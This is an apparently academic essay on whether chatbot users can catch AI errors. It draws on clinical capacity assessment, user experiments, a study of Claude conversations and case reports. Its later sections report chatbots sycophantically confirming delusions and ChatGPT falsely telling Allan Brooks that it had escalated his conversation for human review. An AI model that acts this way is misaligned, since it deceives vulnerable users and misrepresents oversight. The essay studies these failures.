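Having identified the abilities, an assessor has to decide how much of them a person needs. In 1984, Drane proposed a sliding scale, on which the ability a patient needs rises with the risk of the decision. Buchanan and Brock defended it in work that included the 1989 book *Deciding for Others*. On this scale, a patient needs little ability to choose between two similar antibiotics but a lot to decide to stop life-sustaining treatment. In *Re T*, an English court said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required".

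The argument for the scale is that an assessor can wrongly let an incapable patient come to harm or wrongly overrule a capable one. The first mistake does more harm as the danger grows, so it makes sense to demand more before letting the patient decide. Clinicians do apply the scale. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a set of interviews with hospital psychiatrists, includes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing whom an assessor first judged unable to decide what to eat. After a therapist reported that certain foods carried less risk of choking than the staff had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity.

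Readers will disagree about whether this result is sensible or a cheat, and the literature is similarly divided. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) found 41 publications that took a position. Of these, 22 supported the sliding scale. Another 12 accepted only a weaker version, in which the ability required stays the same but the assessor needs stronger evidence of it when the risk is high. The other 7 supported neither.

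The most discussed objection is that the scale allows a patient to be competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it, even though the question is the same. Brock replied that accepting and refusing are separate decisions, reached by different reasoning. Other defenders give up the asymmetry and say that a risky refusal is a good reason to assess the patient, but that the result should apply to both accepting and refusing. Critics also fear paternalism, since a doctor who dislikes a patient's choice can call it risky and require more ability. Defenders reply that risk is one factor among several, and that a patient with strong abilities would still pass. Some critics seem wrong to suspect that complexity is what really matters, since stopping a ventilator is a simple choice but a very risky one.

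For chatbots, a sliding scale follows from the earlier formula for the average harm per answer, e(1 − c)s, in which e is the error rate, c the catch rate and s the severity of an uncaught error. If h is the most harm per answer that anyone is prepared to accept, the catch rate has to satisfy:

c ≥ 1 − h/(es)

Suppose that 1% of answers are wrong and that h is 0.002, on a scale where a typical uncaught error does 1 unit of harm. Users then have to catch 80% of typical errors. If the errors are ten times as harmful, users have to catch 98%. If the errors do only a fifth of the typical harm, as errors in a birthday poem might, users don't have to catch any.

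The weaker version of the scale also applies here, because higher catch rates take more evidence to establish. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that users catch at least 80% of errors could show this with 14 independent trials in which users caught every error. Showing a catch rate of at least 98% with the same confidence would take 149 trials without a miss.

Most of the objections carry little weight here, because the standard applies to the developer's argument and doesn't take away anyone's right to decide. The objection about paternalism would apply again if the developer met the standard by excluding everyone who seemed impaired, a result that disability-rights critics of capacity testing would recognise. A higher standard also doesn't protect anyone by itself. When a patient falls short, the hospital can find someone else to decide, but a chatbot user has no such backup.

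A test of oversight also has to start with the users who agree with the chatbot, because agreeing is the dangerous response when the chatbot is wrong. This reverses the asymmetry in assessing a patient's capacity. Buchanan and Brock thought it reasonable to presume that a doctor's recommendation serves the patient, so refusal needs a closer look, and assessors usually leave patients who agree alone.

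### Where the comparison with capacity fails

Clinicians assess capacity to determine whether a person may make their own decision, whereas overseeing a chatbot requires detecting its errors. The accountant has capacity and still misses the error. A retired nurse with dementia may lack the capacity to decide where to live but still see at once that a dose for a toddler is three times too high. So a developer can't infer whether users will catch errors from whether they have capacity. The four abilities are more useful for explaining why a group of users missed an error than for predicting whether they will miss one.

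The clinicians' rule that an unwise choice doesn't prove incapacity also needs changing. It protects people whose values differ from their doctor's, but the right dose of paracetamol doesn't depend on anyone's values. A developer can show users wrong doses in a safe setting and count how many they catch. Capacity assessors have no known correct answers to check their judgments against, and they often disagree. In an earlier study of 40 disputes in the Court of Protection, Kane and colleagues found 15 in which the professionals contradicted one another and four more in which the judge departed from the experts' shared view. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection judge reaches different conclusion to psychiatrist on capacity* reports a 2021 case in which the local authority urged the judge to accept a psychiatrist's opinion that a young man lacked the capacity to use the internet and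 social media, but the judge found insufficient evidence that he lacked it.

Banner argues that we should expect such disagreement, because capacity judgments are partly judgments about how people ought to think. Suppose a man at a crossing hears that a lorry is running the red lights, understands the warning, and steps out anyway. An observer with no access to his reasoning would conclude that he hadn't weighed the information, because he didn't respond as a person who wants to live should. A clinician who decides whether a patient is "using or weighing" information also relies on norms about which beliefs, values and emotions are appropriate. A checklist can make these norms harder to see, but the clinician still relies on them. Many defenders of the sliding scale agree, and Berens and Kim list ten publications that describe capacity assessment as inherently normative.

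This hardly matters for doses, but people also ask chatbots whether to leave a husband, stop taking lithium or cut off their parents, and many of these questions have no agreed right answer. In those cases, a developer who says that users "failed to weigh" the advice is judging how those users ought to live. Banner wants clinicians to keep assessing capacity but to recognise the norms they apply. Developers could do the equivalent by writing down what they counted as an error and who decided.

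Fogal and Schwan go further and would drop the concept of decision-making capacity from clinical ethics. Their argument relies on two imaginary patients, Hansel and Gretel, who are both 40, moderately paranoid and manic, and refusing to have an infected toe amputated. They have identical abilities and face an equally complex choice. Because of his other illnesses, Hansel would almost certainly die if the infection spread again, whereas doctors could treat Gretel. Fogal and Schwan think most people would overrule Hansel's refusal and respect Gretel's.

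The sliding scale gives this result by classing Hansel as lacking capacity and Gretel as having it. Yet the danger Hansel is in doesn't make his decision any less his own. So if capacity depends on risk, it doesn't measure autonomy, meaning a person's ability to govern their own life. It also conceals that the doctors are overruling an autonomous choice for the patient's own good. And it can't justify overruling him, because the finding that he lacks capacity already assumes that he shouldn't decide. Taking risk out of the test wouldn't help, since any fixed threshold has to treat the two patients alike. Fogal and Schwan would instead measure autonomy by degrees, with a validated instrument, and then weigh it openly against the patient's welfare and values.

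One worry about abandoning capacity assessments is that patients would lose a safeguard. Fogal and Schwan answer that the present system already fails many patients, and that doctors could record their reasons for overruling a patient without mentioning capacity. They grant that capacity assessments at least direct attention to the patient's abilities and the risks. Brock had answered a similar criticism decades earlier by arguing that capacity assessments are meant to settle who decides, so they should consider risk. In 2021, Kim and colleagues responded to earlier calls to abandon capacity, preferring to define its criteria more clearly. Their approach is more practical for now, because Fogal and Schwan left their new measure to future work, and hospitals have to decide about patients today.

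Fogal and Schwan's separation of questions of fact from questions of value suits chatbots well, whoever is right about hospitals. The factual question is how many errors a group of users catches. The value questions are how many uncaught errors are acceptable and what the developer owes the people who miss them. A developer who reports only that users "can oversee" the product answers both kinds of question at once, so nobody outside the company can tell whether users catch nearly all errors or the developer has decided to tolerate many uncaught ones.

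## Whether ordinary and inexperienced users catch errors

Error detection is easiest to measure in adults who are calm and presumably well. Their catch rate is a rough upper limit for everyone else, since illness or distress will seldom make people better at checking. In recent experiments, it ranged from about 17% to 81%, depending on how hard the errors were to spot and whether participants were told to look for them.

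### Plausible wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement. It reports a preregistered experiment (one whose analysis was fixed in advance) with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, which gave the wrong answer to four of them. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could overrule Theta, so the share of wrong answers they overruled measures all four steps of the oversight chain together.

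| What came with Theta's answer | Theta wrong: participants overruled it | Theta right: participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 67% |
| Explanation | 17% | 78% |
| Sources | 32% | 73% |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 80% |

Chatbots normally explain their answers, and participants caught the fewest errors when Theta gave an explanation and nothing else. The explanation made them agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. It also made them more confident in their own answers to the questions Theta got wrong.

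These figures are low partly because the questions were hard. The researchers took the facts from two National Geographic Kids books and kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, which is worse than chance. Many participants would therefore have chosen the wrong answer without Theta's help. People asking about a subject they know would surely do better, but the parent with the feverish child is asking about an unfamiliar one.

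Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants overruled 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions helped, but participants still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers that Theta's explanations contradicted.

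### Who checks, and when

The invented calm user in the earlier oversight chain example doubted and checked about 90% of wrong answers, but real participants opened a source only 25% of the time when Theta gave a wrong answer with sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 did so every time they could. People who opened a source caught 37% of the errors, compared with 24% for people who didn't. They still missed most of the errors, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

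These figures suggest that participants rejected roughly 169 of the 616 wrong answers they saw with sources. In about 112 of those cases, or two thirds, they hadn't opened a source, so they must have relied on what they knew, on suspicion or on a guess. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, but a parent who rejects a wrong dose still doesn't know the correct dose.

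People might check more if checking were easier and they had a reason to. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, and a button that opened a Google search. It offered a small reward for accuracy and used a browser extension to record which pages people visited. On a typical question, about 55% of participants opened at least one ordinary website, not far below the 67% who told Pyae that they double-check information.

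However, 82 people opened a website for every question, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking under certain conditions. Some of them may have checked with other AI tools instead of websites, but many probably described their checking as more selective than it was. Following ChatGPT's notice, "Check important info", means checking selectively, which was the least common pattern.

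People did not check wrong answers noticeably more often than right ones in either experiment. Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source for 27% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people opened a website. Checking depended more on what people expected of the chatbot. Those who generally trusted chatbots checked less, and those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot checked more.

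Checking didn't reliably help either, and participants who visited more websites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people accepted a single page agreeing with the chatbot as enough confirmation. For the chatbot's wrong answers, the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results, so searching could reinforce the error. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many web pages credit Asian elephants, from a better-known study in 2006.

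This seems fair, because real chatbots search the same web pages and can go wrong for the same reason. The researchers had planned to use questions that chatbots had recently answered badly, but newer models answered most of them correctly. The researchers therefore wrote five of the six questions themselves, around easily missed details and conflicting sources. If this is typical, users of better models will have fewer errors to catch, but those errors will be harder to spot. The participants may have been unusually diligent, since most people who started the survey quit when they learned about the browser extension.

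### When someone tells people to check

Asking people to look for errors is a fairer test of whether they can find them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, showed 162 people in the United States facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% were wrong. For example, one placed a Scottish study in Alberta. Participants had to mark each fact as correct or incorrect, using either the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation written by an AI. The researchers excluded work by people who had barely opened this material. The instructions and exclusions in effect supplied the first two steps of the oversight chain, doubting and checking, so the results mostly measure the third, finding the error.

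The published averages for accuracy and acceptance are enough to estimate the catch rate. If a is the share of right answers that people accepted and c is the share of wrong answers they caught, then:

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3c

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives c = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance)/0.6. The table's figures for errors caught and right answers rejected come from that calculation, so they are approximate.

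| Material | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 86% | 72% | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 83% | 65% | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 81% | 87% | 40% | 2% | 25 |

People with the AI explanation missed about 60% of the errors, compared with 26% for people with the article, and were just as confident. They also rejected fewer right answers, which kept their overall accuracy close to that of people with the article, and they took little more than half the time. A developer who looked only at accuracy might therefore conclude that the explanation was nearly as good as the article.

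The comparison is somewhat biased against AI explanations. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought the answer was correct. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have helped more. Still, a user who asks a chatbot to explain a wrong answer may well get a similar justification.

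The best result, 81%, is just above the 80% that the earlier sliding-scale example required for typical errors and well below the 98% it required for errors ten times as harmful. It also came from paid volunteers whose only job was to check and who had the relevant paragraphs in front of them, advantages that the parent at three in the morning doesn't have.

The same arithmetic applies when users approve the actions of an AI agent. Suppose that 1% of an agent's proposed actions are wrong, and that users reject 5% of the right ones. Users will approve 94.05% of all actions if they catch every error and 95.05% if they catch none. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the catch rate from a developer's approval rate unless the developer also reports how many of the approved actions were wrong.

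### Members of the public with medical questions

In the largest of these experiments, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine facing these at home. Participants had to choose a response on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots, without planting any errors, or to a control group that could use anything they normally would. The control group mostly used search engines or their own knowledge.

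| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

The control group was more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition and about as likely to choose the right course of action. The chatbots alone did much better than the people using them.

The losses arose because people often left out details the chatbot needed and often dropped its correct suggestions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Depending on the model, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and the share of people who named one in the end was only about half as large.

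The second loss is more relevant to user oversight, because people had to sort good suggestions from bad. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, meaning that they appeared on a list drawn up by doctors. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If all the conditions in the final answers had come from the chatbot, participants would have discarded about 44% of the wrong suggestions and 31% of the right ones. Their filtering was only slightly better than discarding suggestions at random.

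A few users did better. One seems to have deliberately withheld information and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from mistakes. But one participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In an extreme case, two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other, who had no way of knowing about the first reply, to lie down in a dark room.

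The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. A newer model might ask for the missing details, which would reduce the first loss. It might not reduce the second, because people would still have to recognise which suggestions to act on. Measuring how much has changed would require a similar trial with current models.

### Errors with no visible sign

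An error can also look exactly like a correct answer. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested this on Apple's small language model, which runs on the user's device and which other companies can build into their apps. They collected 3,019 short answers that the model gave with high confidence, 858 right and 2,161 wrong. They then measured 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, and trained two programs to tell right answers from wrong ones using only these features.

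Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the better program would pick out the wrong one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The model's stated confidence was almost no help, since on factual questions it averaged about 99 out of 100 and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Pandey and colleagues describe the programs' results as equivalent to chance, by which they mean below 60%, the level they considered minimally useful. The programs did slightly better than chance, but the difference was too small for any user to rely on.

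The audit covered one small model and no human users, and three comparable models gave figures between 54% and 64%. The 15 features also leave out the answer's meaning, which is how a pharmacist would recognize a triple dose of paracetamol as an error. But the features cover much of what remains for someone who can't judge the dose. Telling that person to read more carefully is poor advice, since it would reveal almost nothing. They have to compare the answer with something outside it. Even asking the model the same question five times and looking for disagreement exposed many of the errors, though few users would think to do this.

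A chatbot can spare users some of this work by admitting when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model that can't answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol.

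These are not overall error rates. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often, but it also answers many questions correctly, and only one model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored higher for factual accuracy on the same test. Suppose that two models each answer 60% of a set of hard questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest and the second on only 5%, they give wrong answers to 23.6% and 2% of all the questions, respectively. The second model avoids about 92% of the first model's errors, a larger share than users caught in any of the experiments.

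### What raises the catch rate

The disclaimer is developers' most common remedy and has the least evidence behind it. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI, with a disclaimer in small print, in bold, in a banner at the top, or not at all. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. But these ratings are hard to interpret, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold one.

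Todkar also argues that disclaimers can create overconfidence, since some participants took them as a sign of honesty. This is plausible, but the only evidence for it is a few written comments. Participants answered questions about trust, but the study didn't test whether any of them caught an error, so it adds little to the June 2026 review's weak and mixed evidence on general warnings.

Hedged wording has more support. Irons and colleagues cite research in which people trusted an AI less and answered more accurately when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Unlike a fixed notice, hedging can be limited to the answers the chatbot is unsure of. This works only if the chatbot hedges the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In Pandey and colleagues' audit, hedging was almost useless for telling Apple's wrong answers from its right ones.

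Sources have the clearest benefit. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding them to a bare answer raised the catch rate from 22% to 32%, and people also agreed with more of the right answers. The links were good, so this is probably close to the most that links can help with questions like these. Fake or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

Adding an explanation to the sources lowered the catch rate again, to 23%, but raised agreement with right answers from 73% to 80%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If its error rate is e, the shares of questions that people finally get right are:

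sources only: 0.734(1 − e) + 0.318e

explanation and sources: 0.799(1 − e) + 0.231e

The second is larger unless e is above about 43%. A developer who wanted users to get as many answers right as possible would therefore add the explanation to almost any real product, even though users would then catch fewer of its errors. This is the right choice for trivia, but it could be the wrong one where one missed error can do more harm than many correct answers do good.

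General suspicion involves a similar trade-off. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Half the participants used a version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and friendly phrases. After allowing for other factors, the friendly version roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer, though it had no significant effect on accuracy. Only seven people mentioned the friendliness when explaining how they had decided what to trust.

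### Children, weak readers and second-language speakers

Bean, Kim and Yazan and their colleagues recruited only adults. Kim, Yazan and Irons recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, whose users are presumably comfortable reading and filling in forms online. Developers can't assume that children, people who read poorly or people using a second language would do as well.

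OpenAI asks teenagers to read the linked sources themselves, but most of the adults who used Theta never did. Teenagers may also have more trouble than adults catching errors without sources. When the adults caught an error, they usually did so without opening a link. Some of them must have relied on general knowledge, and a 13-year-old usually has less of it. The facts came from children's books, so a child who had read them might have done better than the adults, but few children have read about drug doses.

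Some evidence suggests that knowing about chatbots helps inexperienced adults catch errors. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with seven terms, including "hallucination" and "prompt". When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher odds of being right. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. This makes training look promising, but the finding is only a correlation. People who know what a transformer is probably differ from others in many ways, and teaching someone the term might not change how they read a web page.

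Checking also takes more effort for people who read slowly. Irons and colleagues' participants took 46 seconds per answer with the full article and 25 with the AI explanation, and found the article more work. Someone who struggles with written English has even more reason to prefer the explanation, but participants caught the fewest errors when they used it. Searching the web may not help much either. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

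Second-language speakers may have trouble before the chatbot answers. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot sometimes gave too much weight to a minor detail in a message, such as the phrase "Saudi Arabia" in one conversation. A person describing chest pain in a second language might leave out more information or use a word that misleads the chatbot, and so get a worse answer. Difficulty with the language would also make the mistake harder to notice.

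If less fluent users receive more errors and also catch fewer of them, the covariance between the error rate and the catch rate would be negative. Bean and colleagues' results support the first part. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they received the full description, and much less often when people had to describe the problem themselves. But the published averages don't show whether the people who received worse answers also missed more errors. The models were from 2024, and those of 2025 and 2026 may be better at understanding incomplete or clumsy messages. That would shrink the difference in error rates between fluent and less fluent users, but less fluent users would still find it harder to catch the remaining errors.

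## What happens when distressed or impaired users rely on a chatbot

Researchers can measure how many wrong answers calm volunteers catch, but they could hardly justify showing wrong answers to someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. The evidence about distressed and impaired users therefore comes mainly from records of real conversations, case reports and interviews. It shows how the oversight chain fails, but it gives no catch rate to compare with the 17% to 81% for ordinary users.

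### The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the team used software that summarises patterns across many conversations so that researchers don't have to read individual chats. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", which is the risk that a conversation distorts what the user believes, values or does.

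| Kind of distortion | What happens in the conversation | Severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a false belief or fails to challenge it | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong | about 0.05% | none found |
| Action | The user hands personal decisions or messages to Claude | about 0.02% | 0.018% |

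The last column covers conversations with a moderate or severe risk in which the user's words showed that the distortion had happened. For beliefs, the user usually said they now accepted a false claim or had acted on it. For actions, the user had to have followed Claude's guidance and regretted it. These figures are probably too low, since few people return to tell a chatbot how its advice turned out.

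Of the kinds of distortion Sharma and colleagues studied, reality distortion is the closest to an uncaught error. At the severe level, Claude might confirm a delusion or make up information. This risk appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, which they calculate would mean about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

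Opus also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Vulnerability | Short description | Example from the rating instructions | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stable, with good judgement | Is a little nervous about asking for a raise | about 95% |
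| Mild | Under some stress but coping | Is heartbroken after a breakup but sees friends | 1 in 40 |
| Moderate | Acute distress, major disruption or "compromised decision-making capacity" | Has an eight-year-old just diagnosed with leukaemia | 1 in 55 |
| Severe | Acute crisis, with "severely compromised capacity" | Has stayed indoors for two weeks with thoughts of self-harm | 1 in 330 |

Opus was mostly rating people's circumstances and distress, although the word "capacity" suggests a clinical assessment. The parent of the child with leukaemia might have all four abilities that clinicians look for. Sharma and colleagues also told Opus to rate any suicidal thoughts as severe and usually to move people under 18 up a level. Having suicidal thoughts or being under 18 is a good reason to take more care with someone, but doesn't show that the person can't make a decision. The scale does follow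 one clinical rule, that a diagnosis doesn't prove incapacity. It doesn't count a stable, well-managed long-term condition as vulnerability.

The share of conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion rose with vulnerability. Among those conversations, the share with signs that the distortion had happened also rose. The first share roughly corresponds to the error rate e in the earlier covariance formula, and the second to 1 − c, the proportion of errors that users miss.

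This is the best evidence so far that vulnerable users of a real product receive more errors and catch fewer of them, which would make the covariance negative. But the evidence is weak. Opus rated vulnerability and distortion from the same conversation, so a user's claim to be a prophet could raise both ratings. Vulnerable people may also confide more, which would make them more likely to mention what they believed or did afterwards. And the study can't show whether the vulnerability or the distortion came first, since weeks of false confirmation could make a stable person vulnerable.

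The ratings are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise. To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the same seven scales. Opus's ratings matched that person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. Haiku's initial screening also missed about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe.

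### How users responded to distorted claims

About 7,200 conversations had a moderate or severe risk of reality distortion. Users in these conversations most often asked Claude to confirm a belief and then built on the confirmation. They rarely tested the belief against anything else, and the distortion grew in most of the conversations. The most common cause was sycophantic agreement with something the user already thought, and Claude seldom invented the false belief.

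One group of severe conversations involved beliefs about surveillance and persecution. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude treated events such as technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The users repeatedly asked questions like "am I crazy?", which suggests that they had some doubts. But they were asking the same chatbot that had been confirming their beliefs, so its answers were not an independent check.

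Asking a different chatbot doesn't necessarily help. Another group of users believed that they were time travellers, cosmic warriors or other special beings, and they often cited answers from other AI systems as evidence. Two sycophantic chatbots may both agree with a false belief because the same person described it to them.

Distress can also make people check too much. Users with health anxiety repeatedly asked Claude whether they would be all right, even though its medical information stayed the same. They doubted every reassurance equally, so their doubt didn't help them decide which to reject.

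The finding that users rarely resisted is partly a result of how the conversations were rated. Sharma and colleagues told Opus to reserve the severe level for conversations in which the user rarely or never pushed back. A user who kept challenging Claude's false claims might get a rating of "none" and not be counted. The study therefore can't show how often users catch distorted claims, but it does show that when a conversation goes badly wrong, the user is usually helping to build the false belief, which is the opposite of what a deployment safety argument assumes.

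Most people who adopted false beliefs kept them, at least until the conversation ended. In one group of about 50 conversations, people accepted elaborate conspiracy theories, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of them. Few expressed regret. In another group of about 50, people sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it at once, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

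The contrast is less informative than it looks, because Opus counted a distorted action only if the user regretted it. A real difference is still plausible, because a person who sends the wrong message to a girlfriend may know within minutes from her reply, whereas someone who believes a conspiracy theory can explain away any evidence against it. Users may therefore be better at recognising errors that other people react to, although too late to prevent them.

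### What users and a preference model favoured

Sharma and colleagues also sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of each of the three kinds of distortion. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had taken an action they regretted.

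The definitions explain some of this too. People who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. One sign that a user had adopted a false belief was a statement like "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are probably grateful. But the ratings do rule out the hope that users who accept a distorted claim are still uneasy enough to rate the conversation lower.

In the same sample, moderate and severe ratings became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the models had changed, different people were giving feedback, or users had become more willing to confide. Anthropic says its models have become less sycophantic with each generation, but that sycophancy alone doesn't explain the distortion. The main sample is now a year old and covers one company's chatbot, so current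 rates could be higher or lower.

A further experiment tested a preference model, which developers use in training chatbots to predict which answers people will prefer. Opus wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a distorting answer, for example by asking Claude to confirm a claim, and the team kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of these 32 times, and the preference model picked the best answer from increasingly large subsets of the 32. As the subsets grew, the share of distorting answers among its picks would have risen if the model had favored them and fallen if it had penalized them.

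The share of distorting answers on these prompts hardly changed, even though the preference model's training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The result is limited because the conversations were artificial and deliberately difficult. Opus also labelled which answers were distorting, and it sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference.

### When a harmless answer harms a particular reader

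Some answers can hurt a person even though most people would see no error in them. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that this follows from how language models work. A model produces likely continuations of a text, based on what many people have written, so its answers tend to suit a typical user who interprets them in the typical way. Most people would take "Do everyone a favour, please" as a mild request, but someone with paranoia might read it as a threat.

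One example is a man with undertreated paranoid schizophrenia who tells a chatbot, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" The typical answer is to contact the police or go into hiding. This is good advice for someone a cartel is chasing, but it treats the man's delusion as real and may strengthen it. He is unlikely to notice the problem, because the answer fits what he believes.

An outside reader who didn't know about his illness would probably also approve the answer. The error rate e therefore depends on both the reader and the model. If a developer measures e with a benchmark that ordinary readers wrote and marked, the result will be too low for people with paranoia, and the markers won't notice this however careful they are.

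More accurate chatbots would only partly solve this. A chatbot can't tell from one message whether the cartel exists, and a journalist who really is in danger needs the ordinary advice. Even if the chatbot knew the belief was false, it would still have to decide how to respond. Playing along with a delusion is generally harmful, but a psychiatrist might acknowledge the patient's fear without endorsing the belief, gently question the belief, or steer the conversation elsewhere. Garcia and colleagues explain that any of these three can be right, depending on the patient's state at that moment and their trust in the psychiatrist.

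Other harmful messages contain no factual claim to check, so a warning that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't apply to them. Garcia and colleagues cite a boy in Florida who died by suicide after a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character asked him to "come home" to her. The same words might have been harmless to someone enjoying a story.

Garcia and colleagues use invented patients and published cases, which show that the problem can occur but not how common it is. They argue that developers can reduce it but never eliminate it, partly because a chatbot lacks the patient's history and can't see a tense face. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations or asks questions would have more information. Garcia and colleagues accept that questions help, but reply that a person in an acute crisis may be unable to describe their own state. That seems right for a crisis, but less convincing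 for the many calmer conversations in which a simple question would clarify what the user meant.

### Allan Brooks: noticing the error and failing to get it corrected

Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no psychiatric history, who began by discussing thought experiments with ChatGPT and came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world. He kept asking whether this was true, and ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. He eventually recognised that the chatbot had misled him.

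Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole exchange of over a million words with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks in May 2025 that the fate of the world was in his hands. The chatbot also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about security flaws he had supposedly found.

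According to Fortune (2025), Brooks gave up his false beliefs after about three weeks, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. His repeated questions suggest he had doubts much earlier, but for a long time he took them to ChatGPT. He was luckier than the Claude users who took other chatbots' answers as further proof of their beliefs. If Sharma and colleagues had sampled his conversation in its second week, they would have counted him among the people who kept their false beliefs.

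To protect other users, Brooks then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, and it replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Brooks was sceptical and pressed it. ChatGPT insisted that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also raised one manually. When he asked about the report some hours later, it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

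None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. A less sceptical user would probably have stopped there, believing that somebody at OpenAI was looking into it. Another distressed user, who later died, thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, according to Adler.

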